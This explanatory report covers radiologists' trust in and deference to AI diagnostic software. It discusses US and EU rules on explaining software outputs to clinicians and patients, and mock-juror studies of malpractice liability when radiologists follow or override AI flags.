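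We cannot tell from the rejection rate whether clinicians were learning or deferring to the software. Suppose the software flags 100 scans and is right about 85 of them. The table gives invented figures that match the observed fall.

| | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Wrong flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 17 | 13 | 2 |
| Second year, after learning | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Second year, after growing deference | 7 | 5 | 10 |

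In both versions, radiologists reject 12 flags in the second year. If they have learned, they miss far fewer clots and still reject most of the false alarms. If they defer more, they also miss fewer clots, because most flags are right. But they now diagnose a clot in 10 patients who do not have one, and the usual treatment, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding.

To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know which flags were right. A panel of experts could reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the flag or the original report. Radiologists could also record an opinion before the alert appears. Records of bleeding among treated patients, and of later clots among patients whose flags radiologists rejected, would add some evidence.

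Later scans can't replace the panel. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan within 30 days, and the reported percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected a software flag on the first scan for 26 of them. For 8 of the 26, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the second scan, which might have been a missed clot or a new one. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag, both found no clot on 54% of second scans. The radiologist may still have been right the first time, because treatment may have dissolved the clot.

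There may also be explanations unrelated to trust. If radiologists accepted 18 more of every 100 flags and nothing else changed, they would diagnose a clot in about 2 more of every 100 scans. But the paper finds no discernible change in the diagnosis rate, which stayed near 10%. Perhaps the software raised fewer false alarms over time, although the paper describes its core function as consistent. The share of scans flagged each year would help settle this. The group of radiologists also changed. Each appeared in the data for an average of only 1.7 years after the software arrived, so researchers would have to follow the same people to see whether individuals changed their behaviour.

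The paper also emphasises how much radiologists differed. After five years, some rejected about half of the flags, while the median radiologist rejected none. Part of this difference is probably due to chance. A typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month and so saw about seven flags a year. A radiologist who rejects 12% of flags in the long run would reject none of seven about 41% of the time.

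Radiologists who looked at the previews with moderate frequency agreed with the flags 91% of the time, compared with about 81% for both those who looked least and those who looked most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who looked least bypassed the software, while those who looked most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, the heat maps may have helped some radiologists catch errors. But without the correct diagnoses, it is equally possible that close inspection led them to reject good advice.

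### Three departments with unexplained results

Hospital records seldom show how radiologists reach their decisions. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina watched radiologists at work in a major US hospital. One department used AI to look for lung cancer, another for breast cancer, and a third to estimate bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is.

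In all three departments, the software often disagreed with the radiologist's first judgment and gave no reason. This made radiologists less certain, at least initially. Only those looking for lung cancer used the results regularly in their final diagnosis. They questioned each result by relating it to what they already knew and working out why it differed from their own view. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

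This is evidence for both sides of the argument over whether clinicians need a model's reasons. The lack of reasons was an obstacle, and radiologists in two departments never overcame it. The lung radiologists managed without an explanation from the software by working out their own, which took considerable effort when they were already overstretched.

The three tasks also differ in how easily a radiologist can check a result. When software marks a possible nodule on a lung scan, the radiologist can look at the spot again and decide whether it is a nodule or a blood vessel. A bone age of 11 years doesn't point to a particular spot to check, so a list of the bones that raised or lowered the estimate might help more than a reason for a lung mark would. The study did not test this. It also did not establish that the lung radiologists became more accurate, because it examined how people worked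 with the software.

Lebovitz and colleagues point out that people with limited time may not understand an output even when all the data and logic behind it are available. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists rarely opened the chart of features for more than two seconds. Adding explanations without giving radiologists time to read them may therefore do little to change how they work.

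## What regulators and courts require a clinician to be shown

The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed received results without reasons, which US law allowed. Neither US device law nor the EU rules in force in December 2026 require software that reads images to explain an individual result to the clinician. Both require the manufacturer to disclose how well the software performs. Other laws do require reasons, but they cover other kinds of software, protect patients rather than clinicians, or take effect later.

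### The US exemption for advice a professional can check

Congress came close to requiring reasons in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US law on medical devices. The section excludes decision software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions, so a company can sell it without meeting the device rules. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an FDA guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the section.

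1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options for prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

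The exemption lets some software avoid regulation as a device if it shows the reasons for its advice. A company may still sell software that hides those reasons, but it must follow the device rules. Software that analyses images fails the exemption's first condition, so it is a device even if it gives a complete and faithful account of every score.

The FDA revised its guidance twice in January 2026. It issued the first revision on 6 January without seeking public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*), then replaced it with a version dated 29 January. The guidance describes the agency's thinking and does not bind companies, whereas the four conditions are law.

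According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA used to treat software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition and now treats it as failing the fourth. The practical result is the same, but the reasoning now concerns whether clinicians have time to use an explanation. The FDA (2026) thinks a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. In its view, then, showing reasons does not protect a clinician who has no time to read them. Covington notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

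The agency has also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Most of what the FDA recommends showing a professional is a global explanation, which covers the intended patients, the required inputs, and a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The local part covers relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The agency also says it helps to show how the software applied its logic to that patient, for example by matching the record to the criteria in a guideline, but warns against overloading the professional with information.

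### A drug alert and a mammography score

Suppose a doctor prescribes propranolol, a beta-blocker that can narrow the airways, to a patient whose record lists asthma. A program's alert shows the diagnosis, the drug, the rule against combining them and the section of the drug's label that contains the rule. The doctor knows that a specialist has since ruled out asthma, and so can see that the alert is based on an outdated entry and safely override it.

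Now take the German mammogram from the first section, with a region score of 64 and an exam score of 10.

| Condition | Drug alert | Mammography score |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse an image or signal | Met | Failed |
| Uses medical information | Met, with a diagnosis, a prescription and a drug label | Failed, because the input is an image |
| Supports a decision without directing it | Met | Failed, because the FDA regards the score as a specific diagnostic output |
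| Lets the professional review the basis | Met, because the rule and its source are on the screen | Cannot rescue the exemption |

If the drug program showed only "risk 8 out of 10", it would fail the fourth condition and count as a device, because the doctor would not know that the warning depended on the asthma entry.

The FDA gives an example that falls between these two. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites reads a patient's record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. It doesn't analyse the image. The agency would still regulate it as a device, solely because the user cannot tell which information the program considered, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced its recommendations.

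The agency counts both a radiologist's report and a summary of what approved CAD software found, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present", as medical information. A program could therefore apply a published guideline to an unexplained CAD result and qualify for the exemption, even though the doctor could check only the steps after the image analysis.

### What the FDA asks of image CAD

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* lists premarket review, labelling and a quality system among the requirements for device makers. The federal regulation on diagnostic software for suspected cancers also requires a manufacturer to describe the algorithm to the FDA, test the software alone and show that readers perform better with it than without it.

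The labelling must describe the intended patients, users and reading order, the compatible equipment, and situations in which the software may fail. It must also summarise the test results, broken down by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment. This is close to what London asks for, although a regulator can accept a reader study on stored images where London would want a trial. The regulation does not require a reason for an individual score.

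If the display includes a heat map, the reader study tests the map and the score together. A manufacturer can therefore pass without showing that the heat map helps on its own or that it accurately reflects how the model produced the score.

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies want companies to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. They also recommend giving users information when they need it during their work, for instance through an on-screen warning. The principles are not binding, and the words "when available" allow the maker of an opaque model to follow them without explaining any output.

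### The AI Act's duties from 2028

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes broader duties. Article 13 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Where applicable, they must also describe what information the system can provide to help explain its output.

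A vendor must describe any explanation feature its product has, but this duty does not clearly require it to build one. The general duty to make the output interpretable could require more. A radiologist can learn from the manual what an exam score of 10 means in general, but it is unsettled whether the radiologist must also be told why a particular exam scored 10.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and override it. Companies must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the radiographers who lost trust in a poor model still moved towards its wrong answers.

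Both articles apply to most CAD software for medical images. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Industry associations wanted medical devices to follow only the device rules, but lawmakers rejected this in 2026.

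The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act therefore do not yet bind the makers of mammography software.

Some software will be exempt from these requirements for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a program in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, which could matter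 a great deal if public hospitals count as public authorities.

The EU may also narrow the requirements before they apply. The European Parliament and Council have allowed the European Commission to limit duties that duplicate those in device law. In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Taylor Wessing expects the relationship between the two laws to be settled mainly through that revision.

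For now, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires instructions that state a device's intended purpose, performance characteristics and remaining risks. The AI Act already requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though Cuatrecasas notes that staff don't have to reach a specific level. A radiology department can therefore show its staff unexplained scores and still comply with the law if it teaches them about the software's known weaknesses.

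### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness. Medical devices are high-risk under Annex I instead, so a woman recalled because of a mammography score does not have this right. Annex III does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so Article 86 could apply to some hospital software.

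Even where the requirement applies, a hospital could comply without explaining how the software produced a score. In the German case, the hospital could say that a high software score prompted a second look, and that the readers recalled the woman because of what they saw.

Under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person's right to information about how a decision was made depends on how much humans were involved in making it. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The German recall would not qualify, because people reviewed the images and made the decision. Software that removes normal exams from the queue without anyone reading them is much closer to an automated decision.

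A decision may fall under Article 22 even when a clinician is involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a clinic that recalled every woman with a score of 10 without looking at her images could be making automated decisions. But the case concerned loans, and it is unclear how far the ruling extends to medicine.

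In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the court explained what the person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not, because she could not understand it. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, a court or data protection authority would have to weigh the company's interests against hers.

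For a mammogram, such an explanation might be that the exam would have scored 3 without the mass in the left breast. The words "actually applied" also seem to require something like faithfulness, so a heat map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomised would be unlikely to satisfy the ruling. It sets a stricter standard than anything US regulators require for clinicians, but the right to an explanation belongs to the patient and applies only when the decision counts as automated.

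### Performance figures and reasons for one result

Whether a rule helps a clinician judge a particular score depends on which kind of information it requires.

| Rule | Does it cover image CAD in December 2026? | How the model performs | Why it gave one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Yes | Required | Not required |
| US exemption for decision software | No | Recommended for the exemption | The professional must be able to review the basis |
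| Joint principles of 2024 | Yes, but not binding | Recommended | Recommended when available |
| EU device rules | Yes | Required | Not required |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Not until August 2028 | Required | Output must be interpretable, but how far is unsettled |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Not required | Patient can ask about the system's role and the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Only for automated decisions | Not required | Patient can ask about the logic applied |

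Regulators can check claims about a model's performance more easily than explanations of its outputs. If a company states a sensitivity of 90%, an agency can ask for the test data and recalculate the figure. None of these rules specifies a test that a heat map or written rationale must pass, so a general duty to explain every output could lead companies to add displays that look convincing but reveal little about the model.

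### Following or overriding the software in a lawsuit

A clinician who complies with every rule above can still face a malpractice claim. In the United States and Germany, the patient generally has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether relying on an unexplained output is itself a breach. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments that a clinician who does not know what a prediction is based on fails to exercise due diligence, as well as arguments that proven accuracy is enough justification.

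A model's opacity can also affect whom a patient sues. *Explainability matters* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that if it is too hard to prove the software was defective, suing the doctor may be simpler. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should reduce this problem for products sold after 9 December 2026, because it allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

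Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a public judgment, so researchers have asked mock jurors to decide hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Bernstein warned that this could leave the radiologist worse off than if they had missed it without AI.

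In the same research, mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the abnormality, or if they learned the AI's error rates, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors who know that most flags in screening are false alarms can see that radiologists have to reject most of them. If they hear only that the software "found the cancer", they may assume that overriding it was reckless.

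*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment that varied what the radiologist did. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

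When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient and thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. When the radiologist had first read it without AI and then again with the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, which is still more than half. The difference is about 22 percentage points, but could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33. The experiment cannot show whether participants gave credit for an independent opinion or simply for looking twice. The second reading also takes time.

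People judging treatment decisions similarly favor agreement with AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

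In the study's scenario, an AI recommended a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings when the AI recommended the standard dose.

| Participants | Number in the whole study | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 1,202 | 5.45 | 4.74 |
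| German physicians | 248 | 6.03 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 1,358 | 5.24 | 4.73 |

All three differences were statistically significant. But when the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice were rated within 0.3 points of each other in every group. A doctor who rejected the standard dose also departed from usual care, so the ratings in the table partly reflect that. Even those doctors scored above the midpoint of the scale, and the ratings don't establish how a court would rule. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested only one scenario, about treatment. Their German physicians all came from academic hospitals, so most of their experience probably differs from that of a court's expert.

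None of these experiments tested whether giving the AI's reasons would change the outcome, and reasons could help either side. If the software had outlined the bleed on the brain scan, the radiologist's error would probably have looked worse. If it had flagged something the radiologist could show was an old calcium deposit, rejecting the flag would have been easier to defend. If the software gives only a score, the radiologist can defend rejecting it only with the image, the patient's history and the software's error rates.

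The experiments suggest two precautions for a radiologist who overrides an unexplained score. The radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the score and have the software's error rates for similar patients available. A note explaining why the finding looked harmless would presumably help too, but nobody tested that.

Every scenario also began with an injured patient, and in the brain scan cases where the radiologist disagreed with the AI, the AI was right. Jurors seldom hear about the many healthy patients who avoided a needless scan because a radiologist rejected a false alarm. This gives clinicians a legal motive to follow flags they do not believe, as some radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that the further tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort.
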